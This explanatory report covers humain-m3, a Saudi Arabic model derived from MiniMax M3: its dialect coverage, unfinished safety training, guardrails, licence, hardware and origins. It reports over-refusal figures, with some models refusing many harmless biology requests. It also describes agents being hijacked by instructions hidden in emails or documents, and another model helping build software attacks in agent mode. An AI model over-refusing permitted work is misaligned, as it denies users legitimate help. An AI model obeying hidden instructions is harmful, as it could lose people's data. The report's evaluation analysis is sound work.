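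"Coverage" is also vague, because a model can understand a dialect without writing in it. For example, if a user in Casablanca asks in Moroccan Arabic how to renew a passport, the model might give correct instructions in Modern Standard Arabic. That may be fine for a government website, but a company that wants a chatbot to sound like its customers would need to test how well the model writes their dialect, with native speakers as judges.

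*DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) could test how well humain-m3 understands dialects. It has about 3,000 questions that people translated into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic, with versions in English and Modern Standard Arabic. Since the questions are the same, the drop in score from Modern Standard Arabic to a dialect shows how much the dialect itself lowers the model's accuracy. Among 19 open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, performance varied substantially between dialects.

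Humain could run those questions on both M3 and humain-m3. If the Arabic training taught the model dialects, the drop should be smaller for humain-m3 in all five dialects. If both versions lost 15 points in Moroccan, the trillion tokens would have improved the model's formal Arabic without narrowing the gap between the two.

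## Is humain-m3 safe, and whose rules does it follow?

No one can yet say how safe humain-m3 is. Humain opened the research preview before safety training was complete. Neither Humain nor MiniMax appears to have published a safety report or a system card, which describes a model's risks and the tests its developer ran. As of early December 2026, no one outside the companies seems to have tested the model's safety either. The closest evidence is a small test of MiniMax M3 on biology questions and US government tests of other Chinese models.

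In the announcement that GDN Online carried, Humain made release of the weights conditional on "completion of safety training and alignment", but did not explain what this work involved, who would do it or how good the results had to be. Humain does not appear to have announced that the work is finished.

The preview reportedly comes in two versions. One adds a "Saudi alignment guardrail" and turns off thinking and streaming (displaying an answer as the model writes it). The other gives users the full checkpoint, which is the trained model without the guardrail. Humain has not published the guardrail's rules.

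### How a guardrail differs from safety training

Safety training changes a model's parameters. Developers often use pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. If the request is for help poisoning a neighbour, the preferred answer is a refusal. A common method called direct preference optimisation calculates this penalty for each pair:

penalty = −log σ(β × (change in log p of preferred answer − change in log p of rejected answer))

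The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed setting. Both changes are measured from the start of this stage, when they are zero, so σ starts at 0.5 and the penalty at 0.69. If training raises the log probability of the refusal by 10 and lowers that of the harmful answer by 10, the penalty falls to 0.13 with a β of 0.1. Humain has not said which method it is using. Whatever the method, the result is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it.

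A guardrail leaves the parameters alone. A typical one works like this:

1. A filter checks the user's request and blocks it if it breaks the operator's rules.
2. The program adds instructions, for example to respect local customs, and sends everything to the model.
3. The model writes an answer.
4. A filter checks the answer, and the program either shows it or replaces it with a refusal.

The last step may explain why the guarded version has no streaming, since a program cannot take back words the user has already read. Turning off thinking would also keep unchecked reasoning off the screen. Both explanations are guesses based on how such systems usually work.

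*FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2026) describes a guardrail from Qatar, with no known link to Humain's, that checks for both safety and cultural fit in Arabic and English. A Ramadan dinner menu with a wine sauce, for example, would probably pass a filter that checks only for danger but could fail one that also checks for cultural fit. According to a summary of the paper, its developers trained the filter on 468,000 pairs of requests and answers that AI models had scored for harmlessness and cultural awareness.

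Filters also block harmless requests by mistake, and these can easily outnumber the harmful requests they block. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of those but also blocks 2% of the rest. It then blocks 90 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 96% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Adding cultural or political rules widens the range of requests that a filter can block.

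### What happens when someone downloads the weights?

A guardrail runs on the host's computers, so it applies only to people who use the host's service. Once Humain publishes the weights, a company in Jordan could run humain-m3 on its own machines with a different guardrail or none.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also distinguishes between safeguards in a model and safeguards in the system around it when it tests models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It warned that the developer's online service might give different results, especially in safety tests. A good safety score from Humain's guarded version would therefore be weak evidence that the downloadable model is safe.

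Refusals learned in training are harder to remove than a guardrail, but a determined user can get around them too. CAISI notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist attempts to trick the model. Safety training can still prevent a lot of accidental or casual harm, because most people use a model without modifying it.

### What a test of M3 found

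The only scored outside test of M3's refusals covers just biology. It uses the benchmark from *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models refuse legitimate research requests. The benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set ask for help with the same task, but the first concerns an ordinary human protein, the second a protein from a dangerous germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third a protein from a toxin or an even more tightly controlled germ. There are another 15 prompts that a model should refuse.

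Each model receives each prompt five times, and three AI judges from other companies classify the answers. VibeCodingScientist (2026), in *Add MiniMax M3 (post-v1.1, rotated v1.3 council)*, a contribution to the benchmark's public code, added M3's results two days after the model's launch:

| Type of prompt | Refused by MiniMax M2.7 | Refused by MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Should be refused | 72% | 80% |
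| Toxin or tightly controlled germ | 14% | 29.4% |
| Dangerous germ | 6% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary human protein | 6% | 21.3% |

M3 answered 15 of the 75 requests that it should have refused, and it refused 50 of 235 harmless ones. The benchmark combines the two rates into Youden's J, which would be 1 for a model that made no mistakes:

J = share of harmful prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

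M3's J is 0.80 − 0.213 = 0.59, compared with 0.66 for M2.7. Grok 4.20, from the American company xAI, scored 0.787, the highest of the 19 models that Weidener and colleagues tested in May. VibeCodingScientist's page also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which refused every harmful prompt but also 57% of the harmless ones, for a J of 0.43. So M3 is less cautious than Opus 4.8 but, by this measure, better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

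The 8-point improvement on harmful prompts could be due to chance. The margin of error on the difference between the two MiniMax models would be about 14 points even if all 75 answers were independent, and they aren't, because they come from only 15 different prompts. The increase in needless refusals is larger and more likely to be real, although the panel of judges changed between the two tests.

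Weidener and colleagues also found no sign that a developer's region predicts how often its models refuse. Refusal rates for the 141 research prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and the individual company mattered much more than its region. M3's Chinese origin is therefore no reason to assume that it, or a model built on it, is lax about biology.

Counting refusals also misses answers that include a warning but still give some help. Nine of 18 models often gave such answers about the most sensitive targets. It is unclear how M3's results carry over to humain-m3, which has since been trained on a trillion more tokens and has had some safety training, which is unfinished.

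### What government testers have covered

Neither CAISI nor its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), appears to have published a test of MiniMax M3 or humain-m3. Both have tested other Chinese models and can do so quickly. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot released on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. humain-m3 was at the same stage in September, when people could use it but its weights had not yet been released.

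The GLM-5.2 test suggests what to look for in a model based on M3. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it never refused when it worked as an agent on 10 tasks that involved building attacks on software. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when nothing in the request sounds malicious.

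MiniMax built M3 mainly for programming and agent work, so humain-m3 may have the same weakness. This is an inference from another company's model, but it means a test made up only of chat questions would be incomplete. Humain's score on AraTrust, a multiple-choice test, is even weaker evidence of safety.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document that an agent will read. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried worked on it, but attacks designed for the model were more successful. Hijacking would matter to a ministry that lets humain-m3 read its email, because a stranger's message could cause it to lose data even if all its staff were well-meaning.

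Other developers of open-weight models publish far more about safety than Humain, which has published nothing for humain-m3 comparable to the safety chapter in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That chapter is about 40 pages long and covers biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, hacking and child safety. It includes tests by two outside companies, Gray Swan and Irregular. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, nearly the same as M3. By Reflection AI's own measurements, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

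### Could the Arabic training have weakened M3's refusals?

Training on Arabic text alone could weaken refusals for the same reason it could weaken M3's programming ability. News articles, books and forum posts contain very few examples of an assistant refusing a dangerous request, so the pretraining penalty L hardly rises if the model becomes less likely to refuse. Replaying old text would protect refusals only if that text included examples of them.

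The position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a model derived from an open-weight model does not automatically keep the original's safety properties. It recommends that developers compare the new model's safety with the base model's and check for losses after each major change. The paper does not measure how much safety is lost.

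Refusals can change a lot from one version to the next. M3 refused harmless biology requests about three and a half times as often as M2.7. The changes are not always improvements. Weidener and colleagues found that the J of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% lower than that of earlier versions. But these new versions went through their developers' usual safety work, so they don't show how training a finished model on a trillion tokens of Arabic changes it.

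The effect also depends on which copy of M3 the Arabic training started from, which Humain hasn't said. If MiniMax used the finished M3, the new text could have weakened the refusals the model already had. If it used a copy saved before post-training, the model had hardly any refusals to weaken and had to learn them afterward.

A tester could measure the effect by sending the same harmful and harmless requests to M3, the September preview and the final model. The test would need to be much larger than the biology one. If M3 refuses 80% of harmful requests and humain-m3 refuses 70%, a tester needs roughly 290 different requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With 15 requests, the tester couldn't distinguish the drop from chance.

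### Is the model less safe in Arabic than in English?

Models can learn to refuse a request in one language but not in another, because safety training uses examples written in particular languages. MiniMax hasn't disclosed how many of M3's safety examples were in Arabic. RefusalBench is in English, so its results don't show how well a model refuses requests in Arabic.

*Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2025) reports "substantial disparities" in safety among five leading models tested in Arabic, some built for Arabic and some multilingual. This comparison between models doesn't establish whether each one is safer in English. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* reports strong safety results for Humain's earlier model, but the Humain Chat app may have its own filters that contributed to them.

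A safety filter trained on formal Arabic could misread dialect. In Levantine Arabic, people say *tuʾburnī*, literally "may you bury me", to someone they love, and the filter might take this for a sign of suicidal thoughts. It might also miss a real threat written in Moroccan dialect or in Latin letters. Fanar-27B's weaker results in dialect are another safety concern, because a model that misunderstands a request cannot reliably judge whether it is harmful.

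This would be fairly simple to test. Native speakers could translate a few hundred harmful and harmless requests from English into Modern Standard Arabic and several dialects, and a tester could compare how often humain-m3 refuses each version. The tester would need to score each dialect separately, because an overall Arabic score would hide differences between them. If the model refused 90% of harmful requests in English, 85% in Modern Standard Arabic and 60% in Moroccan Arabic, its safety training would need more Moroccan examples.

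### Do Chinese political limits carry over?

Chinese models have a reputation for avoiding subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Weidener and colleagues cite a study by Pan and Xu, which found that models from China refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than other models do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, also lists censored answers among the shortcomings of DeepSeek's models. But NIST's announcement is openly partisan. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", an argument that would also apply to American models in Saudi Arabia.

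A model can also answer a question by repeating the official line. CAISI (2025) measures this by scoring each answer on the percentage of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points it agrees with, then averaging the scores over all questions. For example, an answer that agrees with two of a question's five talking points scores 40%. This method detects biased answers that a count of refusals would miss.

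M3 may have fewer such limits than other Chinese models. *MiniMax M3 Answers Questions Other Chinese AI Models Refuse* describes users who got answers about Tiananmen Square, Taiwan and Xinjiang where DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models refused or gave stock replies. These are informal reports without scores, and results depend on the exact wording of a question, according to the article. The reports also don't show whether the answers were accurate or slanted.

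It is unknown how much of M3's political behaviour humain-m3 inherited. The Arabic training may have weakened that behaviour, since Arabic media cover China from many angles, or it may have left it unchanged on subjects that rarely come up in Arabic. Asking both models the same questions in Chinese, English and Arabic, and scoring the answers as CAISI does, would give a first estimate.

If humain-m3 avoided the subject of Xinjiang, it would still be hard to tell whether the cause was MiniMax's training, Saudi preferences or both. China's treatment of the region's Uyghurs, who are mostly Muslim, has drawn wide criticism, but Saudi Arabia signed a letter to the United Nations in 2019 supporting China's policy there. Asking M3 the same question would help to identify the cause. If M3 answers fully and humain-m3 doesn't, the difference was introduced after MiniMax trained M3.

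### What could "Saudi alignment" mean?

The narrowest meaning of "alignment" is knowledge of local customs. *Saudi-Alignment Benchmark* (Alhassoun, Alkhanen et al., 2025) uses the term for a test of how well models fit Saudi cultural norms and know Saudi subjects. Humain similarly described ALLaM 34B as aligned with Islamic and Middle Eastern culture. A model aligned in this way would know when a guest should refuse more coffee, and that a Ramadan schedule needs a break at sunset.

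It could also mean obeying Saudi law. The country's Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 allows up to five years in prison for producing or sending material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy. These terms are broad, so a cautious company has a reason to block much more than a court would punish. If Humain wrote its guardrail to comply with this law, the model might refuse to help a student write a critical essay about religion.

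The most controversial meaning is agreement with the government. Asking the model who was responsible for the 2018 killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi would test for this directly. A US intelligence assessment released in 2021 concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved the operation, which the Saudi government rejects. The crown prince also chairs Humain. A good answer would include both the US conclusion and the Saudi rejection of it, while a guardrail that protects the state might block the question or limit the answer to the official position.

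Nothing published so far shows which of these the guardrail covers. It is also unclear who decides what the model itself learns about Saudi values. Someone at one of the companies has to write or approve the examples of good and bad answers used in training. 王 credits Humain's team with adapting M3 to local culture, but accounts differ on who did the training.

### The case for local values

Humain argues that existing AI serves Arabic speakers and Muslims badly. When it launched ALLaM 34B in 2025, it cited more than 400 million Arabic speakers and 2 billion Muslims, and promised answers "grounded in our language, values, heritage and history". That promise was about ALLaM, but the same argument applies to humain-m3. 硅星人Pro argues more practically that general models don't yet cover the region's religious, social, legal and historical background well, and that an agent that doesn't understand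 local constraints may do a task wrongly. For example, an assistant with good Arabic could still make the mistake of booking a business lunch in Riyadh during Ramadan.

The alternatives aren't neutral either. Anthropic's models refuse far more biology requests than most others because of choices an American company made, and Weidener and colleagues describe picking a model for research as a decision about access policy. A Saudi customer of Anthropic uses a model whose rules were written in San Francisco. It is reasonable for Saudis to want rules closer to their own views, and Humain could hardly sell Saudi schools a model that ignored what parents expect.

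This argument is strongest for a product used inside Saudi Arabia and weaker for a model meant for all Arabic speakers, who live in more than 20 countries and include Christians and non-believers. For example, a restaurant owner in Beirut who asks for a wine list has no reason to want an answer that follows Saudi rules.

### The case against a state's rules

Critics fear that a state-owned company will censor the model and justify it as "values". Saudi courts have imposed long prison sentences for online posts. In 2022, an appeals court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years for posts on Twitter, though later rulings shortened the sentence. A government that punishes such posts might well want a chatbot to avoid the same opinions. Unlike a newspaper censor, a chatbot can also give each user a fluent, friendly explanation that omits the unwelcome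 part.

The disagreement extends to what counts as a safe answer. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* judges answers from both the government's and the opposition's point of view. If someone asks how to organise a peaceful protest, for example, a government that bans protests may regard any help as harmful, while an opposition group would regard a refusal as harmful. A single safety score can reflect only one of these views, and readers usually aren't told which.

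Open weights address part of the criticism. Once they are public, a newspaper in Tunis could run humain-m3 without Humain's guardrail, which it could never do with a closed Saudi chatbot. But most people will use whatever their school, bank or ministry offers them. The downloaded model will also keep the values it learned in training, which are harder to notice than a blocked answer.

Humain could make the dispute much easier to settle by publishing the guardrail's rules and telling users when it has blocked an answer. Researchers with access to both versions of the preview can already put the same hundred questions about religion, law and politics to each, with thinking turned off in the full checkpoint too to match conditions. If only the guarded version refuses a question, the guardrail is the likely cause. If both refuse, the cause is probably in the weights, and running the same questions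 on M3 would show whether it predates the Arabic training.

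## Who can use humain-m3, and under what licence?

As of early December 2026, the only known way to use humain-m3 is through Humain's own platform, Humain Node. Humain planned to publish the weights in October, but neither it nor MiniMax appears to have announced a release. Under the licence Humain has chosen, researchers could use the downloaded model for free, as could small businesses that credited and notified MiniMax. Companies earning more than $20 million a year from products that use the model would need MiniMax's written permission.

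### Access through Humain Node

Developers reportedly need a Node account and must request access to humain-m3. The limited tier comes with the Saudi guardrail, and the research tier gives access to the full checkpoint. Users can type requests into a playground, a web page for trying out models, or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which is better suited to larger jobs such as testing the model on 5,000 customer emails.

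Node reportedly offers global, in-Kingdom and sovereign hosting. Providers define these labels differently, but in-Kingdom hosting should mean the servers are in Saudi Arabia, and "sovereign" usually adds limits on who can operate them or see the data. A Saudi hospital that must keep patient records in the country would need one of these two. It is unclear whether the humain-m3 preview comes with all three options.

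Humain does not appear to have published prices for humain-m3. LLM Reference's *HUMAIN Node Models* (2026) listed none on 7 September.

Humain wants Node to offer leading models from around the world as well as its own. Middle East AI News describes the aim as a marketplace where a business can switch models without rebuilding the rest of its system. In early September, LLM Reference's catalogue listed humain-m3 as the only model on Node, although such catalogues can be incomplete.

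Researchers can't rely on a hosted preview to stay the same, as a downloaded copy would, because Humain can change the model at any time. If a team in Cairo measures humain-m3's Egyptian Arabic in September and another team repeats the test in December, a different score might only mean that Humain had updated the model.

### Has Humain released the weights?

Humain-m3 has probably not been released yet, although this is hard to confirm from outside. In the announcement that GDN Online carried, Humain said the release was "currently targeted for next month", meaning October, once safety training was complete. As of early December, neither Humain nor MiniMax appears to have announced a release, a delay or a new date. Humain could have uploaded the model without announcing it, which anyone can check on its Hugging Face page.

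LLM Reference lists the weights as "Not released", but it last updated that entry on 7 September, so the entry says nothing about October.

The wait is long by MiniMax's standards. MiniMax published the weights of M3.1 Flash four days after launching it, while humain-m3 has been in preview for three months. Safety training may have taken longer than Humain expected. That would be a good reason to wait, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

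Alhamawi (2026) reports in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* that Humain has since promoted an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters, billed as the world's largest, which will be available in Saudi Arabia in December. This is a different model, about seven times the size of humain-m3, so its arrival would not fulfil the September plan.

People who want to run a model on their own machines today can download MiniMax M3, which lacks humain-m3's Arabic training. M3's model card shows about 189,000 downloads in a month.

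### What the licence allows

Humain plans to release humain-m3 under the MiniMax Community License, which already covers M3. MiniMax's licence for M3 is short. It lets anyone use, copy, change and share the model for non-commercial purposes, as long as every copy includes the copyright and permission notices. Commercial users have two further duties:

1. They must display "Built with MiniMax M3" prominently, for example on a website, in the app or in the product's documentation.
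2. They must email MiniMax. If the products and services that use the model bring in $20 million a year or less, a single notice is enough. Above that, they need written permission beforehand.

The same rules apply to modified versions. Here is how they would work for some typical users:

| User | What the M3 licence requires |
|---|---|
| A university lab studying Arabic grammar | Keep the notices in any copy it shares |
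| A start-up whose tutoring app earns $2 million a year | Display the credit and send MiniMax one email |
| A bank earning $50 million a year from an advice service that uses the model | Display the credit and get written permission first |
| A ministry with a free chatbot for citizens | Probably the same as the university lab |
| A company using the model to summarise its own contracts | Unclear |

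The last case is unclear because the licence defines commercial use in two ways that don't fully match. The general definition covers any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", which could include saving money on office work. But the duties apply to commercial use "for your products or services", and a summary used only within the legal department is neither a product nor a service. In a discussion of the licence on Hugging Face, one user objected that a strict reading would make almost everything commercial.

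The revenue limit is also open to interpretation because it covers revenue from products that use the model, not the whole company's revenue. A bank with billions in revenue could argue that its free chatbot earns nothing and needs only the one-time notice, but MiniMax could reply that the chatbot supports paid accounts. The licence also doesn't set a fee or say how MiniMax will judge requests, so a start-up that expects to pass $20 million should ask for permission well in advance.

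Nvidia's model card (2026) describes M3 as ready for non-commercial use and doesn't mention the route for small businesses, possibly because the licence's opening grant covers only non-commercial purposes and commercial use is addressed only in the later conditions. Even a company earning less than $20 million would be wise to get MiniMax's written confirmation before building its main product on the model.

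### Models derived from humain-m3

If a medical company trains humain-m3 further on Arabic patient leaflets and sells the result to clinics, it must still credit and contact MiniMax, because its model is also a modified version of M3. However, the company may keep its new weights secret. Some software licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a modified program to share its source code on the same terms, but MiniMax's licence does not require this.

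If Humain uses M3's licence text unchanged, the credit will name MiniMax, not Humain, and large Saudi companies will need permission from MiniMax, in Shanghai, to use a model that the Saudi state paid for. Humain could avoid this by adapting the text or by agreeing with MiniMax that Humain can grant permission. Humain's own rights may come from a separate contract for the commission, which neither company has published.

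### What the licence forbids

An appendix bans five kinds of use, whether or not money is involved:

- producing or spreading content that applicable laws prohibit
- supporting any military purpose
- exploiting or harming children
- spreading false or misleading information with intent to cause harm
- promoting discrimination, hate speech or harmful behaviour against groups

The first ban limits what users gain by running the model without Humain's guardrail. A writer in Riyadh could download humain-m3 and get an essay that the guardrail would have blocked. But if the essay broke Saudi law, the writer would also breach the licence. A newspaper in Tunis would normally have to follow Tunisian law instead. If the newspaper sold subscriptions, it would probably count as a commercial user and have to credit MiniMax.

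The military ban has no exception for Saudi Arabia's armed forces. Read literally, it covers software that plans meals for a barracks as well as software that selects targets. A separate agreement with MiniMax could allow some military uses, but none is public.

It is unclear how MiniMax would enforce these terms. The licence does not state which country's law applies, which courts would hear a dispute or what happens after a breach. MiniMax could sue for breach of copyright.

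### How MiniMax's terms vary

M3's licence is more generous than the one for MiniMax's earlier model, M2.7. The M2.7 licence, listed in ScanCode LicenseDB as *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, requires written permission for all commercial use, even by a one-person business. Several Hugging Face users thanked MiniMax for the change.

M3's licence has no list of excluded countries. If Humain adopts it unchanged, a company in Paris or Chicago will have the same rights under it as one in Jeddah. Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models, reports that the licence for H3, MiniMax's video model, excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Another clause covers outputs used in those places, so a studio in Dubai should check the terms before using H3 to make an advertisement for French television.

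Atlas Cloud also points out that H3's licence covers the downloaded model, and that customers who only use H3 through an API never accept it. Similarly, everyone who uses the humain-m3 preview is covered by Humain Node's terms, and the MiniMax Community License will apply to them only if they download the weights. Future users should read the licence file that comes with humain-m3, because MiniMax has used different terms for each of three models.

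### Open weights, not open source

M3's licence begins with almost the same words as the MIT License, one of the most common open-source licences, but its added restrictions mean it is not open source under the most widely accepted definition. That definition, from the Open Source Initiative, requires a licence to allow use in every field, including business and the military, and M3's licence restricts both. MiniMax labels the licence "other" on Hugging Face instead of choosing a standard open-source one.

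"Open weights" is more accurate because it means only that people can download the parameters. Humain plans to release humain-m3 this way but has not yet done so.

### How many chips does humain-m3 need?

Once the weights are out, the main obstacle for most people will be memory, because a server has to keep all 428 billion parameters ready. The memory they need depends on how many bits the server uses to store each one:

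memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

MiniMax released M3 at 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation saves memory by rounding each parameter so it can be stored in fewer bits. The table shows the smallest number of Nvidia chips that can hold the weights. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, and the newer Blackwell Ultra has up to 288 GB.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | H200 chips | Blackwell Ultra chips |
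|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 856 GB | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 428 GB | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 214 GB | 2 | 1 |

Actual file sizes differ slightly from those in the table. SemiAnalysis gives M3's exact size as 427,040,140,160 parameters, or 854 GB at 16 bits. Quantised versions are usually a few percent larger than listed because they also store scaling factors for groups of parameters.

These minimums sometimes leave too little room. Three Blackwell Ultra chips have 864 GB in total, which leaves only 8 GB for everything else. Operators also usually divide a model evenly among two, four or eight chips. In practice, the 16-bit version therefore needs eight H200s or four Blackwell Ultras. Dell's page for M3 lists its XE9680 server with H200 chips as compatible. That server holds eight H200s, with 1,128 GB in total.

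Most of the remaining memory goes to the keys and values from attention, which the server stores for every token of every conversation in progress. At 16 bits, M3's design requires:

- **Keys and values:** 2 × 4 groups × 128 numbers × 2 bytes × 60 layers = 122,880 bytes per token
- **Extra keys for selecting blocks:** 128 numbers × 2 bytes × 57 layers = 14,592 bytes per token

The total is about 137 kilobytes per token. A 10,000-token conversation takes 1.4 GB, and one that fills the context window takes 144 GB. MiniMax Sparse Attention doesn't reduce this memory use, because a later token may need any block.

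With the 16-bit weights loaded, the eight-chip server has 272 GB of memory left. That is enough for nearly 200 conversations of 10,000 tokens at once, or only one that fills the context window. Four H200s running the 8-bit version have 136 GB left, slightly too little for one full window unless the operator also compresses the keys and values.

At the rental price of $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier for training, eight H200s cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 for a year of continuous use. Two would cost about $53,000 a year. A ministry or a large bank could easily afford either. A university group might rent the larger server for a week, at about $4,000, to run tests. Humain will have far more hardware than it needs for this model. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports plans for about 27,000 more chips, starting with Blackwell Ultra in the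 last quarter of 2026.

MiniMax publishes a smaller, 8-bit version of M3, and another developer offers a 4-bit version, *MiniMax M3 AWQ INT4*, on Hugging Face. humain-m3 would need its own smaller versions because the Arabic training changed the parameters. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but 4 bits is riskier. The AWQ method uses sample text to identify which parameters matter most, so a developer who used only English samples could damage the model's Arabic without noticing. Before relying on a 4-bit humain-m3, an operator should test it and the 16-bit version on the same Arabic questions, including some in dialect, and compare the answers.

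## Why did a Saudi state company commission a Chinese developer?

Humain has explained why it wanted a better Arabic model, but not why it chose MiniMax to make one. The usual explanations, such as speed, cost and independence from American suppliers, come from commentators. Speed has the most support, because M3 was available in June 2026 and none of Humain's other partnerships was likely to produce an Arabic model by September.

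### What Humain said and what others inferred

Humain said in the announcement carried by GDN Online that it aims to develop world-class AI for Arabic and make advanced models easier to use through Humain Node. It added that it invests in and works with leading AI companies around the world. It did not mention the price, other candidates for the job or the risk of losing access to American models.

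The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times interviewed Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute for *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026). Chen believes Humain chose a Chinese model partly because China's open models now perform among the best in the world. Chen also argues that an open base keeps costs manageable and gives the Saudis a system they can control and upgrade. These arguments are sensible, but nothing in the article suggests that Chen knew how Humain made its decision.

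Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) presents the kingdom as deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing major American partnerships. That fairly describes the result, but it doesn't show that Saudi leaders chose MiniMax for diplomatic reasons.

### Could Humain have trained its own model?

Humain already had ALLaM 34B, which it says it built from the ground up. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) lists ALLaM among the national models based on Meta's Llama. Both can be right, because the ALLaM family includes models of each kind. The Saudi team had therefore used both methods, but its published models were far smaller than M3.

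A South Korean project gives an idea of what a larger model would have required. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, includes A.X K1, which a group led by SK Telecom trained from scratch. It has 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and learned from about 10 trillion tokens. Pretraining took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, within a project of about four months:

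73 days × 24 hours × 1,024 to 1,536 chips ≈ 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours

At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that would cost $5.4 million to $8.1 million, compared with roughly $280,000 to $1.5 million for humain-m3's Arabic training. Staff, data and failed runs would add to both figures. Humain could still have afforded the more expensive option, and four months is not much longer than the three from M3's launch to humain-m3.

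Matching M3's quality would have been the harder part. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that all the national models trained from scratch are far behind the best models, and that about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters. By starting from M3, Humain benefited from MiniMax's research as well as its computing.

### Humain's other partners

Humain also had agreements with four Western companies that develop AI models:

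| Partner | Announced | Published terms | What it was to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (US) | November 2025; investment in February 2026 | More than 500 megawatts of data centres; $3 billion from Humain | Grok models for use in Saudi Arabia |
| Cohere (Canada) | July 2026 | At least 50 megawatts of computing capacity | Joint Arabic and specialised models |
| Mistral (France) | 24 August 2026 | Hundreds of millions of euros | Models for cybersecurity and voice, and later for Arabic |
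| Microsoft (US) | 26 August 2026 | No sum | ALLaM on Microsoft's platforms, and engineers to help customers |

The xAI deal is mainly about data centres and shares. Elon Musk presented the data centre plan, which relies on Nvidia chips, at a US-Saudi forum in Washington, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Zawya reports that the agreement also covered Grok, xAI's family of models. Humain later invested in xAI, and its investment became a stake in SpaceX when SpaceX took over xAI, according to Wamda's *HUMAIN takes significant minority stake in xAI through $3 billion Series E* (2026).

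Microsoft's role is to distribute Arabic models that Humain already has. In their joint announcement (2026), the companies said they planned to offer ALLaM in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, and in Copilot, its office assistant.

Cohere and Mistral were closer alternatives to MiniMax, because both agreed to work on new Arabic models. But Cohere's computing capacity in Saudi Arabia is not due until the last quarter of 2027, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN, Cohere to build Arabic AI models*. Semafor adds that Canada, Cohere's home country, had only recently repaired relations with Saudi Arabia after a long dispute over human rights. Mistral (2026) announced its collaboration ten days before humain-m3 and gave no date for an Arabic model.

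These deals also help Humain find customers for its data centres. Cohere will use Humain's computing capacity, and Mistral will explore doing so. Humain's planned venture fund has a similar purpose. *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the fund will invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employing people in the country. MiniMax has not publicly made such a commitment. Its deal looks more like an ordinary purchase of a model Humain needed.

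### Was speed the reason?

Humain announced humain-m3 94 days after MiniMax launched M3. Neither Cohere nor Mistral could realistically have delivered a new model by then. A Saudi team might have trained one in four months, but it would have had to start earlier and risk a much weaker model.

Speed explains why Humain started from a finished model, but not why it chose M3, since any open model would have saved the early stages of training. One possible reason is the lack of large American alternatives. Liu cites a Hugging Face report from August, which found that the largest and best-performing Chinese open model was bigger than any American lab's in almost every month of 2026. Meta had supplied the most popular base for national models, but Chavez reports that the company's AI chief considered the new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form.

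Size and timing also favoured M3 over some Chinese rivals. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than six times as many as M3, and its weights came out on 27 July. Choosing it would have meant running a much larger model and completing the Arabic training in five weeks. Nobody outside the companies knows whether Humain considered Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen or any other model.

### Was cost the reason?

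Humain is under some pressure to save money. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF has said explicitly that its companies must rely less on state funds. Davis sees Humain's planned share sale partly as a response to that demand.

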